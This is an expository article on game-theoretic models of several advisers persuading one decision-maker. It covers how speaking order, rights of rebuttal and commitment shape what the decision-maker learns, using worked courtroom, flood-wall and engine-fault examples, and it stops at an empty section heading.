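# Order of speaking and rights of rebuttal when several advisers try to persuade one decision-maker

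## What does it mean for advisers to speak together, in turn or in reply?

Many decisions rest on advice from people who care how the decision turns out. A judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, a minister hears rival lobbies, and a company board hears two division heads who want the same money. Economists study these situations as games of strategic communication, asking what self-interested advisers will reveal and how much a decision-maker who knows their interests can learn from them. When there is more than one adviser, someone must also choose a procedure. The advisers can give their advice simultaneously or one after another, and the rules may or may not let them reply to each other. The decision-maker can rarely change the facts or her advisers' interests, but she can often choose the procedure.

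A *sender* is an adviser who supplies information and has his own preferences about the outcome. The *receiver* listens to the senders and then acts. She is unsure about some fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and starts with a probability for it, her *prior*. After hearing the senders, she uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, to revise that probability into her *posterior*. She then takes whatever action is best for her given the posterior. In the standard models, everybody knows everybody else's preferences, and the senders can influence the receiver only through information, not through bribes or threats.

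*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) gives a real example of advisers replying to each other. When the group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants, each side hired an economist as an expert witness. Both economists analysed the same admissions data, but they chose different statistical models and came to very different conclusions. As the case went on, each released rebuttals to the other's reports.

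### What "order" can mean

A procedure like the Harvard one gives a sender up to three separate opportunities: to see the other side's case before settling his own, to have the last word before the decision, and to speak a second time.

If the two economists file sealed reports on the same day, neither having seen the other's work, they are following a *simultaneous protocol*. It remains simultaneous even if the judge reads the plaintiff's report first, because the label depends on what each sender knows when he chooses what to say, not on when the reports are filed or read. If Harvard's economist instead writes after reading the plaintiff's report, the protocol is *sequential*, and he gets both to see the other case and to have the last word. If the plaintiff's economist may then file a *rebuttal*, he gets a second turn and also takes the last word from Harvard. Anyone who compares trials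 with and without a rebuttal is therefore changing two things at once, and may credit the extra turn with an effect that comes from who spoke last.

A receiver who consults her advisers one at a time can also choose how much of the earlier advice to pass on. Li and Norman point out that a later sender who knows what she has already heard has less room to manipulate her, but can aim his disclosures at whatever doubt remains.

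Sequence alone does not affect a receiver who follows Bayes's rule. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a single sender never gains by releasing his information in stages if the receiver is Bayesian, but he often can if she departs from Bayes's rule. So in the Bayesian theory, order matters only because senders react to one another. Whether real listeners also respond to order itself is a question for psychology.

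### Experiments, evidence and talk

The answer also depends on what senders can say. A man selling a used car might agree in advance that a garage will inspect the brakes and send its findings straight to the buyer. He chooses the inspection but cannot control the result. In this literature, such an inspection is an *experiment*, and the model in which senders influence the receiver only by choosing experiments is called *Bayesian persuasion*. The seller might instead have *verifiable evidence*, such as service receipts that he can withhold but not forge. Or he might just say that the car runs beautifully. This is *cheap talk*, because he can say it freely whether or not it is true, and the buyer cannot check it.

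Fréchette (2017) distinguishes cheap talk, verifiable evidence and Bayesian persuasion by whether the receiver can verify the message and whether the sender can commit in advance to a way of reporting. In cheap talk, neither is possible. With verifiable evidence, the receiver can check the message but the sender cannot commit, and in Bayesian persuasion the sender can commit fully.

Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, explains why talk fails to persuade a buyer when the seller wants the sale whatever the state of the car. If some phrase made buyers keener, owners of bad cars would use it too, so a buyer who understood this would learn nothing from it. Talk can inform her only if something else changes, for instance if the seller's interests partly match hers. Receipts that nobody can fake make good news credible. They also make silence look suspicious, so a seller may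 produce even a mediocre service history because hiding it would look worse.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) predict that a sender with more power to commit transmits less information when his messages are verifiable and more when they are not. A seller who can bind himself to showing only certain receipts avoids the suspicion that would otherwise force him to show them all. When buyers can't check what a seller says, commitment can make his otherwise worthless words informative. At full commitment, verifiability no longer affects how much the receiver learns. In the laboratory, participants responded to commitment in the predicted directions, although some senders gave it too little weight, revealing too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they were not.

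There is no reason to expect the order of speaking to matter in the same way for experiments, verifiable evidence and cheap talk. A later sender can add to an earlier experiment but cannot undo its result. With verifiable evidence, a reply may matter because the second speaker holds a document that the first left out. With cheap talk, a reply is just another claim that the receiver cannot check, and it helps her only if the two senders' interests make their claims worth comparing.

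### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard example of Bayesian persuasion, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), has one sender. Most work on several senders builds on it.

A judge must convict or acquit. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict, as the prosecutor wants). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, meaning whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, and he must by law report all the results.

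If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty and nobody else, which is 30% of the time. He can do much better with an imperfect one. His best test always incriminates a guilty defendant, and it incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. For a hundred defendants it works out like this:

| | Test incriminates | Test clears | Total |
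|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the test clears a defendant, the judge knows that he is innocent. When it incriminates him, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which meets the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she does. The prosecutor wins 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and knows why the prosecutor picked this test.

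The test *splits* the judge's belief, which starts at 0.3 and ends at 0 with probability 0.4 or at 0.5 with probability 0.6. The probability-weighted average of these posteriors is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, equal to the prior. The average posterior equals the prior for any experiment and any Bayesian receiver. As Little explains, if the judge expected, on average, to be more convinced of guilt after the hearing, she ought to raise her estimate now. A sender therefore can't shift her beliefs in his favour on average, and can only choose how they spread out.

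Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that some experiment can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. This makes the model tractable, because the sender can choose a split directly instead of designing an investigation. The split then determines the test. The probability of a result in a given state is the posterior probability of that state after the result, times the overall chance of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. For an innocent defendant and an incriminating result, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

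The averaging rule also shows why 60% is the ceiling. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts with probability *p*, convictions contribute at least 0.5*p* to the average posterior. That average must equal 0.3, so *p* cannot exceed 0.6. The same limit appears on a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief, where the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. Splitting lets him reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. His best line runs from the origin to the point where the payoff jumps to 1, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the upper boundary formed by such lines the *concave closure* of his payoff.

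The prosecutor's test doesn't make the judge right more often. With no investigation, she acquits everybody and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, she is right in all 40 cases where she acquits and in 30 of the 60 where she convicts, which is also 70. She learns something from the test, but only as much as suits the prosecutor, which is the usual reason for wanting a second adviser.

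Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide a bad result. They defend this assumption for the courtroom case by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 ruling in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors would disclose evidence against the accused anyway. Ordering another test after a disappointing result does not help the prosecutor either, because he could have included that follow-up in the original plan, as Kamenica (2019) observes in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. Outside the courtroom, the closest matches are public taste tests and registered drug trials, whose design the company must file before it enrols any patients.

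Little considers the insights of commitment models "primarily technical" and thinks the models fit poorly with most of what political scientists observe about campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. That seems a fair warning about applications, but the models are still useful where nobody can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior, so the commitment model gives an upper bound on what a lone persuader can achieve.

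### When one outcome is more informative than another

To judge whether one speaking order is better for the receiver than another, we need to compare what she learns under each. This is usually done with a ranking that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. Test A is *more informative* than test B if every receiver, whatever her options and stakes, does at least as well with A as with B. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when B's results can be reproduced by adding random noise to A's. For example, the prosecutor's test is equivalent to a perfect test with three in seven of its "innocent" results relabeled at random as incriminating. *Full revelation*, where the receiver learns the truth, is at the top of the ranking, and a test with no content is at the bottom.

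In between, many pairs of tests have no ranking, which is why Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, describes Blackwell's order as partial. For example, the prosecutor's test is neither more nor less informative than a fingerprint search that finds a match for five in twelve guilty defendants and never for an innocent one. A match raises the belief from 0.3 to 1, and no match lowers it to 0.2. The judge prefers the search because she would be right in 82.5 cases out of 100 instead of 70. But an employer who will hire a defendant only if the chance of guilt is below one in ten prefers the prosecutor's test. It lets her hire 40 defendants in every 100 whom she knows to be innocent, while the search is useless to her because it never lowers the chance of guilt below 0.2.

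The problem gets worse with more than two possible states. If there are three suspects, one test might settle whether Smith did it and another whether Jones did it, and which test is better depends on the decision. For this reason, theorems about speaking order often establish only that one procedure is *never less informative* than another, which leaves open the possibility that the two cannot be ranked. Li and Norman also count two experiments as equivalent if they lead the receiver to the same actions with the same probabilities in each state.

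### Working out what several senders will do

An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only their own plan. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this concept to senders who commit at the same time. Its example is Uber and Lyft each signalling local demand to a driver who works for both.

When senders move in turn, we can find an equilibrium by *backward induction*. We first work out what the receiver will do at every belief she could hold after the last sender has spoken, then what the last sender will do at every belief he could hold when his turn comes, and so on back to the first sender. Each sender therefore correctly predicts every reply when he makes his choice, and nobody can gain from a threat that he would not carry out when his turn came.

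When advisers persuade with experiments, a sender can announce a test well before anyone sees its result. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) therefore treats the order in which senders commit to their tests separately from the order in which results come out. In Wu's model, each result is public before the next sender designs his test. In Li and Norman's, the senders post their tests one after another and all the results arrive at the end. This difference doesn't matter in Li and Norman's model, because a later sender can design a test that reveals more only if an earlier test gives a certain result, as though he had already seen that result.

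## How does the prospect of a reply change what the first speaker says?

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who faces no opponent wins a conviction in 60% of cases, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. Wu adds a defence lawyer. The prosecutor chooses a test, everyone sees the result, and the lawyer may then order another test before the judge decides. The lawyer gets 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction, regardless of guilt. No one, including the lawyer, knows whether the defendant is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge's threshold for convicting is still 0.5.

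To find out what the prosecutor will do, we have to start with the lawyer.

### The lawyer's best reply

Suppose that after the prosecutor's test, the judge puts the probability of guilt at *μ*. This is her *interim belief*, since the lawyer may still change it. If *μ* is below 0.5, she is about to acquit, so the lawyer does nothing and gets 1.

If the decision-maker's interim belief in guilt, *μ*, is above 0.5, she will convict unless the lawyer acts. He wants to lower her belief to 0.5 as often as possible, but her posteriors must average *μ*, so any test that sometimes lowers her belief must sometimes raise it. He does best if the unfavourable results leave her certain of guilt. If she ends at 0.5 with probability *q* and at 1 otherwise, then 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*) = *μ*, so the lawyer's payoff is *q* = 2 − 2*μ*.

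At *μ* = 0.75, for example, 75 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The lawyer orders a test that clears all 25 innocent defendants and 25 of the guilty ones, and proves the guilt of the other 50. Half of the 50 cleared defendants are guilty, so the judge puts each one's probability of guilt at 0.5 and acquits. The lawyer wins these 50 cases by conceding the rest.

This requires the judge to acquit at exactly 0.5, whereas she convicted in the version with one sender. Wu shows that she must break the tie in the lawyer's favor. If she convicted at 0.5, there would be no equilibrium, because the lawyer could always improve on a test that aimed for 0.49 with one that aimed for 0.499, and so on.

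### The prosecutor's choice

The prosecutor wins whenever the lawyer loses, so his payoff is 0 at interim beliefs up to 0.5 and 2*μ* − 1 above that. His old test is now worthless, because it leaves the judge at 0 or 0.5 and she acquits at both. He could use a stricter test, which still incriminates every guilty defendant but fewer innocent ones. An incriminating result then carries more weight, and the lawyer's reply rescues fewer defendants:

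| Judge's belief after an incriminating result | How often the test incriminates | Convictions among those cases, after the reply | Convictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 80% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The more accurate the prosecutor's test, the more convictions he wins, so he runs the perfect test. Wu gets the same answer from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the interim belief. The payoff is 0 up to a belief of 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. The concave closure is the straight line from 0 at certain innocence to 1 at certain guilt, and its height at the prior is 0.3. Since the payoff lies below this line everywhere except at its two ends, full revelation is his only best choice. Wu calls the method *recursive concavification*. We draw the concave closure for the last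 sender, work out how his reply changes everyone else's payoffs, and repeat for the sender before him.

The conviction rate therefore falls from 60% to 30%, and the judge is now right in all cases, up from 70 out of 100. In this example, the outcome would be the same if the lawyer went first.

Wu also shows that a sender with rivals never does better than he could alone, and never worse than if he revealed the truth, since he can always do that. He may do worse still if he isn't allowed to speak. The prosecutor gets 0.6 alone, 0.3 against the lawyer, and 0 if he has to keep quiet.

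### Stable beliefs

Li and Norman solve the same kind of game without drawing graphs. Their method is easier to use with many senders because it reduces the problem to a short list of beliefs.

The judge acquits at beliefs between 0 and 0.5 and convicts between 0.5 and 1. Li and Norman prove that we need to consider only the ends, or corners, of such ranges, which here are 0, 0.5 and 1. If a test left the judge at 0.7, the last sender could split that belief into 0.5 and 1 and do no worse. At 1 she would still convict, and at 0.5 she would choose the action he prefers, because Li and Norman assume that she settles ties in his favour. With more than two possible states, the ranges become many-sided regions, but the number of corners is still finite if the receiver has finitely many actions.

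Call the set of corner beliefs *X*, and number the senders from 1 to *n* in the order they speak. The stable beliefs are found as follows:

- *X*ₙ contains the beliefs in *X* where the last sender cannot gain from any split.
- *X*ₙ₋₁ contains the beliefs in *X*ₙ where the sender before him cannot gain from any split onto other beliefs in *X*ₙ.
- The same step, repeated for each earlier sender, ends with *X*₁.

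An earlier sender can ignore beliefs outside the later senders' set, because if he produced one, they would split it back onto that set. The set can therefore shrink but never grow as we work back to the first sender. It never becomes empty, since nobody can split a belief that is already certain. If the prior is in the resulting set, *X*₁, the first sender need not say anything. Otherwise he chooses the split of the prior onto *X*₁ that suits him best.

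In Wu's trial, the lawyer is content with all three corner beliefs because he already wins at 0.5 and can change nothing at 0 or 1. So *X*₂ is {0, 0.5, 1}. The prosecutor gets nothing at 0.5 but would win half of those cases by splitting that belief into 0 and 1, so he removes 0.5 from the set. That leaves {0, 1} as *X*₁, and the only way to split a prior of 0.3 onto 0 and 1 is to reveal the truth.

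### The silent second speaker

In this equilibrium the lawyer says nothing. The prosecutor has already revealed everything, so there is nothing left to test.

Wu, and independently Li and Norman, found that however many senders there are, there is always an equilibrium in which at most one of them provides any information. Wu calls this a *silent equilibrium*, and Li and Norman call it *one-step*. Li and Norman also show that every equilibrium has the same outcome as one in which only the first sender provides information.

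Their proof takes any equilibrium in which, say, three senders each run a test, and has the first sender run all three. The later senders then have no need to run theirs. A later sender also can't gain by adding something else, because he can only refine the combined test, and he could have made the same refinement in the original equilibrium but chose not to. The senders after him would react to it as they would have before, so he has no reason to make it now.

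Wu disagrees about how far this goes. In a 2021 revision of his paper, he constructs an example with eight possible actions where the first sender gets an expected payoff of 2, which he cannot get in any equilibrium with only one informative speaker. The example depends on beliefs at which the receiver is indifferent between two actions. She deters the second sender from running a different test by choosing the action he likes less if he does. Li and Norman's rule that ties go to the last sender excludes this. The disagreement seems minor in practice, because Wu shows in the version published in 2023 that with two senders and finitely many actions, looking only at silent equilibria loses nothing except for special combinations of payoffs.

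The lawyer's right of reply matters even if he never uses it. If the court abolished it, the prosecutor would go back to his old test, convictions would double, and the lawyer's success rate would drop from 70% to 40%. Li and Norman describe the later senders' preferences as constraints on what the first sender can do, and these constraints apply whether or not anybody replies. So we can't judge the value of a right of reply by how often people use it or how much new evidence their replies contain.

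For the same reason, the silence has to be voluntary. A lawyer who stays silent because he has nothing to add has already influenced the prosecutor's test, but a lawyer whom everyone expected to stay away has had no effect on it.

### Senders who want opposite things

The trial has a fully revealing equilibrium because the prosecutor and the lawyer have exactly opposed interests, meaning their payoffs always add up to the same total. Wu proves that every such game with two senders has a fully revealing equilibrium.

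At any interim belief, the second sender replies as well as he can, which includes making every split of the belief that would help him. Splitting the belief before his turn therefore cannot raise his expected payoff. Because the senders' payoffs add up to a constant, such a split cannot lower the first sender's expected payoff either. The first sender can therefore make his test more and more precise without losing by it, until it reveals the truth, so no other test gives him more than full revelation.

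Wu shows that the result also holds with more than two senders if two of them have exactly opposed payoffs, wherever those two come in the order and whatever the others want.

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, use a related argument for opposed senders who choose their tests simultaneously. Either sender can reveal the truth alone, so each can guarantee himself at least what he would get if the truth were known. Their payoffs add up to a fixed total, so neither can get more.

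Wu's theorem shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, if neither sender cared what the receiver did, their payoffs would still add up to a constant, but saying nothing would also be an equilibrium. Li and Norman show that every equilibrium is fully revealing if, at each corner belief where the receiver is still uncertain, at least one sender strictly prefers that she learn the truth. The trial meets this condition because the only such belief is 0.5, where the prosecutor strictly prefers that she learn the truth.

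It is tempting to think that any two advisers who rank the options in opposite orders would do. Wu shows that they may not. In his counterexample, the receiver chooses between left, centre and right, and there are two possible states, A and B:

| Payoff to | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sender | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Second sender | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Receiver in state A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Receiver in state B | 0 | 2 | 3 |

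The receiver picks left if the probability of B is below 1/3, right if it is above 2/3, and centre in between. The prior is 2/3. The first sender chooses a test that leaves her belief in B at 1/3 or 1 with equal chances, so she picks centre or right equally often. His expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 1.33 if he revealed the truth. The second sender does not change a belief of 1/3, because the centre option gives him 3, whereas revealing the truth would give him 4 only one time in three. The receiver gets 2.5 on average instead of the 3 she would get with full information.

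The two senders disagree about left and right, but both prefer a sure compromise to a gamble between the extremes, so both benefit from keeping the receiver unsure. This can't happen when no compromise is available. Ravindran and Cui point out that if the receiver has two options and the senders care only about which one she takes, any two who disagree count as exactly opposed. The theorem therefore fits a verdict of guilty or not guilty much better than it fits a sentence, an award of damages or a budget.

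Wu suggests that the courtroom example can justify the adversarial system, in which each side makes its own case to a neutral judge. That seems right for verdicts, but only if a real defence lawyer can do what the lawyer in Wu's example can.

### What the result needs

Wu's lawyer can order any test for free. Suppose instead that each test costs him a fifth of what an acquittal is worth to him. If the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.9, a reply would win an acquittal in one case in five, which only just covers the cost, so he doesn't reply. The prosecutor can therefore stop at a test that leaves the judge at 0.9. That test incriminates a third of all defendants, and the judge convicts all of them, although one in ten is innocent. The lawyer is as silent as he was when tests were free, but his silence no longer means that the truth has been revealed. The higher his costs, the less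 his right of reply restrains the prosecutor, and the more innocent people the prosecutor can get convicted. When a test costs as much as an acquittal is worth, the conviction rate is back to about 60%.

Often the right test doesn't exist. In *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, Ni, Shen and Tang (2023) object that real senders can carry out only very restricted experiments. The lawyer's reply at 0.75, for example, needed a test that cleared every innocent defendant and exactly a third of the guilty ones, and no such test is available. Ravindran and Cui find that when opposed senders move simultaneously, competition can even reduce what the receiver learns if the available tests are very limited. Avoiding this doesn't require an unlimited choice of tests, though. A version of their result still holds if each sender has one basic test that he can repeat as often as he likes,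 as when a company decides how many patients to enrol in a trial.

The argument also works only if each sender can reveal the whole truth. If one expert understands the engineering and another the finances, neither can do so alone. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study simultaneous senders who each observe one component of the state. Their result that full revelation is an equilibrium requires conditions on the prior, unless the receiver can commit in advance to how she will act on what she hears. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* covers two senders who each know part of the state. The order in which they commit to their tests changes the payoffs if they want to cooperate in some states and if the sender whose result comes second can, by committing first, make a credible threat that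 limits the other's choice of test.

The argument also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. This matters little for the judge, who can see how each test was designed and what it found, but the prosecutor has to predict the reply. Suppose he thinks the lawyer will reply with probability *r*. The perfect test wins him 30% of cases either way. His old test, made just strict enough to leave the judge slightly above 0.5, wins almost 60% if the lawyer doesn't reply and almost nothing if he does, or about 0.6 × (1 − *r*) on average. The old test is better for the prosecutor whenever *r* is below one half. So a reply doesn't have to be certain to change his choice of test, but in this example it has to be more likely than not.

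Real lawyers may also know things the judge doesn't, such as whether the client has confessed to them. Both sequential models exclude this. Ravindran and Cui allow it in their simultaneous game and find that full revelation still occurs for all but a few special payoffs, as long as no sender starts out close to certain.

Finally, the judge must be a competent Bayesian who knows how each test works and gives its result the right weight. The receiver in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* under-reacts to evidence because her new belief is a weighted average of her prior and the correct posterior. If Wu's judge did the same and put more than 5/7 of the weight on her prior of 0.3, even conclusive proof of guilt would leave her belief below 0.5. She would acquit everybody after a perfect test, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by revealing the whole truth at once, and the lawyer would have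 no need to reply.

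## Is speaking last an advantage?

In Wu's trial, it makes no difference whether the prosecutor or the defence lawyer speaks last, because their interests are exactly opposed and the judge learns the truth either way. When advisers agree about some things but not others, the order can change the result, and the last speaker isn't always the one who gains.

### Three walls and two advisers

Li and Norman give a simple abstract example in a 2019 working paper, which could describe a town council choosing between a low, a middle and a high flood wall. The river is either safe or dangerous, and the council's belief is the probability it assigns to danger. The low wall is best for the council if that probability is below 1/3, the high wall if it is above 2/3, and the middle wall in between. Whether or not the river is dangerous, adviser 1 ranks the walls middle, high, low, and adviser 2 ranks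 them high, low, middle. Adviser 2 might be a contractor who builds only high walls and would rather the council built a low wall than gave a rival the contract for the middle one. The prior is 1/2, so without advice the council builds the middle wall.

Suppose adviser 2 speaks first and adviser 1 last. At beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3, the council already builds the middle wall, which adviser 1 wants, so he does nothing. He splits a higher belief into 2/3 and 1, and a lower one into 0 and 1/3. The council is indifferent at 1/3 and 2/3, and ties go to the last speaker, so it builds the middle wall at both. If adviser 2 leaves any doubt, the council will therefore sometimes build the middle wall, the result he likes least. So he reveals everything, and the council builds the low wall half the time and the high wall the other half.

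Now suppose adviser 1 speaks first. Adviser 2 is content with any belief of 2/3 or more, which gets him the high wall. He splits any uncertain belief below that onto 0 and 2/3, because this produces the high wall as often as possible. Adviser 1 therefore cannot get the middle wall and aims for his second choice, the high wall. His best option is to split the prior onto 0 and 2/3 himself. If the belief ends at 2/3 with probability *q*, then (2/3)*q* = 1/2, so *q* = 3/4.

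Suppose the council gets 2 from the middle wall on any river, 3 from the low wall on a safe river or the high wall on a dangerous one, and 0 from the low wall on a dangerous river or the high wall on a safe one. These payoffs give the cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3.

| Who advises | Low wall | Middle wall | High wall | Council's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or adviser 1 alone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2 |
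| Adviser 2 alone | 25% | 0% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Adviser 1, then adviser 2 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Adviser 2, then adviser 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 3 |

Both advisers prefer the high wall to the low one, and neither order produces the middle wall. So both want adviser 1 to speak first, while the council wants him to speak last. Speaking last helps adviser 2 but hurts adviser 1.

Adviser 1 can't commit. He would like to tell adviser 2, "Leave the council at 2/3 and I won't interfere." But if he has the last word, he will interfere, and adviser 2 knows this and reveals everything. Speaking first solves this problem because it leaves him no later turn in which to break his promise. Adviser 1 would do just as well to waive his turn, since adviser 2 alone produces the same 75%.

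A council that let its advisers agree on the order between themselves would therefore get the order that is worse for it.

### When it pays to open

Adviser 1 gains from speaking first because it ties his hands. With three or more possible states, there can also be a more direct advantage, because the first speaker chooses which doubts to leave. In the published version of their paper, Li and Norman illustrate this with three equally likely states, which we can think of as three possible causes of an engine fault, A, B and C. They take as given five stable beliefs, which neither adviser wants to refine. The mechanic may be certain of one of the causes, evenly divided between A and B, or evenly divided between B and C. The advisers' payoffs are as follows:

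| Payoff to | Certain of A | Certain of B | Certain of C | Divided between A and B | Divided between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adviser 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If adviser 1 speaks first, he runs a test that shows only whether the cause is A. One time in three the mechanic becomes certain of A, and two times in three she is undecided between B and C. On average adviser 1 gets 2/3 and adviser 2 gets −1/3.

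Adviser 2 would much rather have left her unsure between A and B, but he can't make her forget what she has learned about A. He can only separate B from C, which would lower his average payoff from 0 to −1/2, so he stays silent. If he speaks first, he tests for C instead and the payoffs are reversed, so each adviser gets 2/3 by speaking first and −1/3 by speaking last.

### Where to put an extra adviser

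In their working paper, Li and Norman use the three walls, with a prior above 2/3, to argue that adding an adviser does not always help the council. At a prior of 0.8, adviser 1 alone moves the council's belief to 2/3 with probability 0.6 and to 1 with probability 0.4, and gets the middle wall in the first case. If adviser 2 speaks after him, the council builds the high wall for certain. Despite the apparent loss of information, the council is no worse off, because at 2/3 it is indifferent between the middle and the high wall. With the payoffs above, it gets 2.4 either way.

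The published article has a better example with four actions, here a low wall, two middle walls and a high wall. The cut-offs between them are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Adviser 2 again likes the high wall best and the middle walls least. Adviser 1 likes the low wall least, and when he is the only adviser, he splits any uncertain belief above 1/2 into beliefs of 1/2 and 1. From a prior of 0.8, the council's belief moves to 1/2 with probability 0.4 and to 1 with probability 0.6. At 1/2 the council builds a middle wall, which is strictly better for it than the high wall at that belief, so it benefits from the advice.

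If adviser 2 is added at the end and adviser 1 still leaves the council's belief at 1/2, adviser 2 will split that belief onto 0 and 2/3, and adviser 1 will get the low wall a quarter of the time. To prevent this, adviser 1 splits the prior onto 2/3 (probability 0.6) and 1 (probability 0.4), where adviser 2 has no reason to add anything. The council now builds the high wall whatever the test shows, as it would have with no advice, so adding adviser 2 has made adviser 1's advice worthless. In slides from 2020, Li and Norman explain that earlier senders may disclose less to avoid a more radical disclosure by the newcomer.

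If adviser 2 is added as the first speaker instead, he faces the same problem as in the three-wall example. Adviser 1 will turn any doubt he leaves into some chance of a middle wall, so adviser 2 reveals everything.

Li and Norman prove that adding a sender at the front never makes the outcome less informative, whatever the senders want, except for special payoffs that make some sender exactly indifferent between different outcomes. *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* specifies that the existing senders must keep their order. In the proof, a new first speaker comes last in the calculation of stable beliefs, so he can only remove beliefs from the list of stable beliefs. A less informative outcome would have to include a belief that some existing sender would have wanted to split further, and such a belief was never on the list.

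This doesn't quite show that the receiver learns more, because the old and new outcomes may be impossible to rank. With only two states, they can be ranked. A belief is then a single number, and unless nobody tells the receiver anything, the old outcome leaves her at one of two numbers, one on each side of the prior. The new outcome can't leave her strictly between those two, so it spreads her beliefs at least as widely, and she does at least as well as before. With three states, the old outcome might put her beliefs at the corners of a triangle, and the new one might move one corner so that the triangles overlap but neither contains the other. Whether she gains then depends on what she has to decide.

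No similar guarantee exists for any other position. Li and Norman start with an example where adding a sender at the end does harm. To show that adding one in the middle can also do harm, they place another sender after the newcomer, one who loses from any extra disclosure. This last sender never speaks, so the outcome is the same, but the newcomer is now in the middle. A newcomer who prefers full revelation, however, will bring it about from any position.

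Having a new adviser speak first is therefore safe when his aims are unknown, but it isn't always best. In the three-wall example with a prior of 1/2, suppose the council already has adviser 2 and is thinking of adding adviser 1. The council's payoff stays at 2.25 if adviser 1 speaks first, but rises to 3 if he speaks last.

### The last speaker compared with speaking at once

Whether speaking last is an advantage depends on whether you compare it with speaking first or with speaking simultaneously. Adviser 1's case shows that speaking last can be worse than speaking first. But Li and Norman find that it is never worse than speaking simultaneously, as long as the two outcomes can be ranked.

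Their argument starts from another of their results, that simultaneous persuasion is never less informative than sequential persuasion. They compare it only with simultaneous equilibria in which nobody randomises between tests, and they assume that senders can correlate their tests in any way they like. So if the outcomes can be ranked, the simultaneous one contains at least as much information. The last speaker could supply whatever is missing to reproduce the simultaneous outcome, and nobody speaks after him to change it. If he doesn't do this, he must be at least as well off with the sequential outcome.

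In the three-wall example, the council learns the full truth when the advisers speak simultaneously. If the council were still uncertain and built the middle wall, adviser 2 would reveal the truth. If it were still uncertain and built either of the other walls, adviser 1 would run a further test to get the middle wall some of the time. With a prior of 1/2, adviser 2 therefore has a 50% chance of getting a high wall when they speak simultaneously, and speaking last raises this to 75%. Adviser 1 gets the same result either way.

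Li and Norman point out that the opposite happens when two firms compete on quantity. Suppose production costs nothing and the market price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If both choose output at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, as in Stackelberg's model, it produces 6, the other's best response is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The leader gains by producing more, and the follower can't undo this. An adviser who speaks first can't take back what he reveals either, but in equilibrium he never reveals more than simultaneous advisers would. He may reveal less, and the follower can always reveal the rest.

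Later movers also do better in some other kinds of competition. In *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, Deng, Fu and colleagues study contests for a prize in which players arrive over time and see how much effort earlier rivals made. They find that a player who moves later always has a higher expected payoff.

The engine example doesn't meet the condition that outcomes can be ranked. Neither adviser wants to refine either of the divided beliefs, so if they spoke at once, they could end up with either adviser's favourite test. These tests, one only for A and the other only for C, can't be ranked. An adviser who would get −1/3 by speaking last could therefore get 2/3 by speaking simultaneously, if they happened to settle on his test.

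Li and Norman call the effect of taking turns on the earlier speakers ambiguous, but they don't give an example of one who loses. Their reasoning suggests that the first speaker never does. If nobody wants to refine a belief when everyone speaks at once, nobody will want to refine it later in a sequence either, so the first speaker can reproduce the simultaneous outcome whenever he prefers it. If the outcomes can be ranked, the speakers in between can do the same by adding the missing information. In these cases, every adviser would then at least weakly prefer taking turns, and the loss would fall on the receiver.

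### Reporting last but committing first

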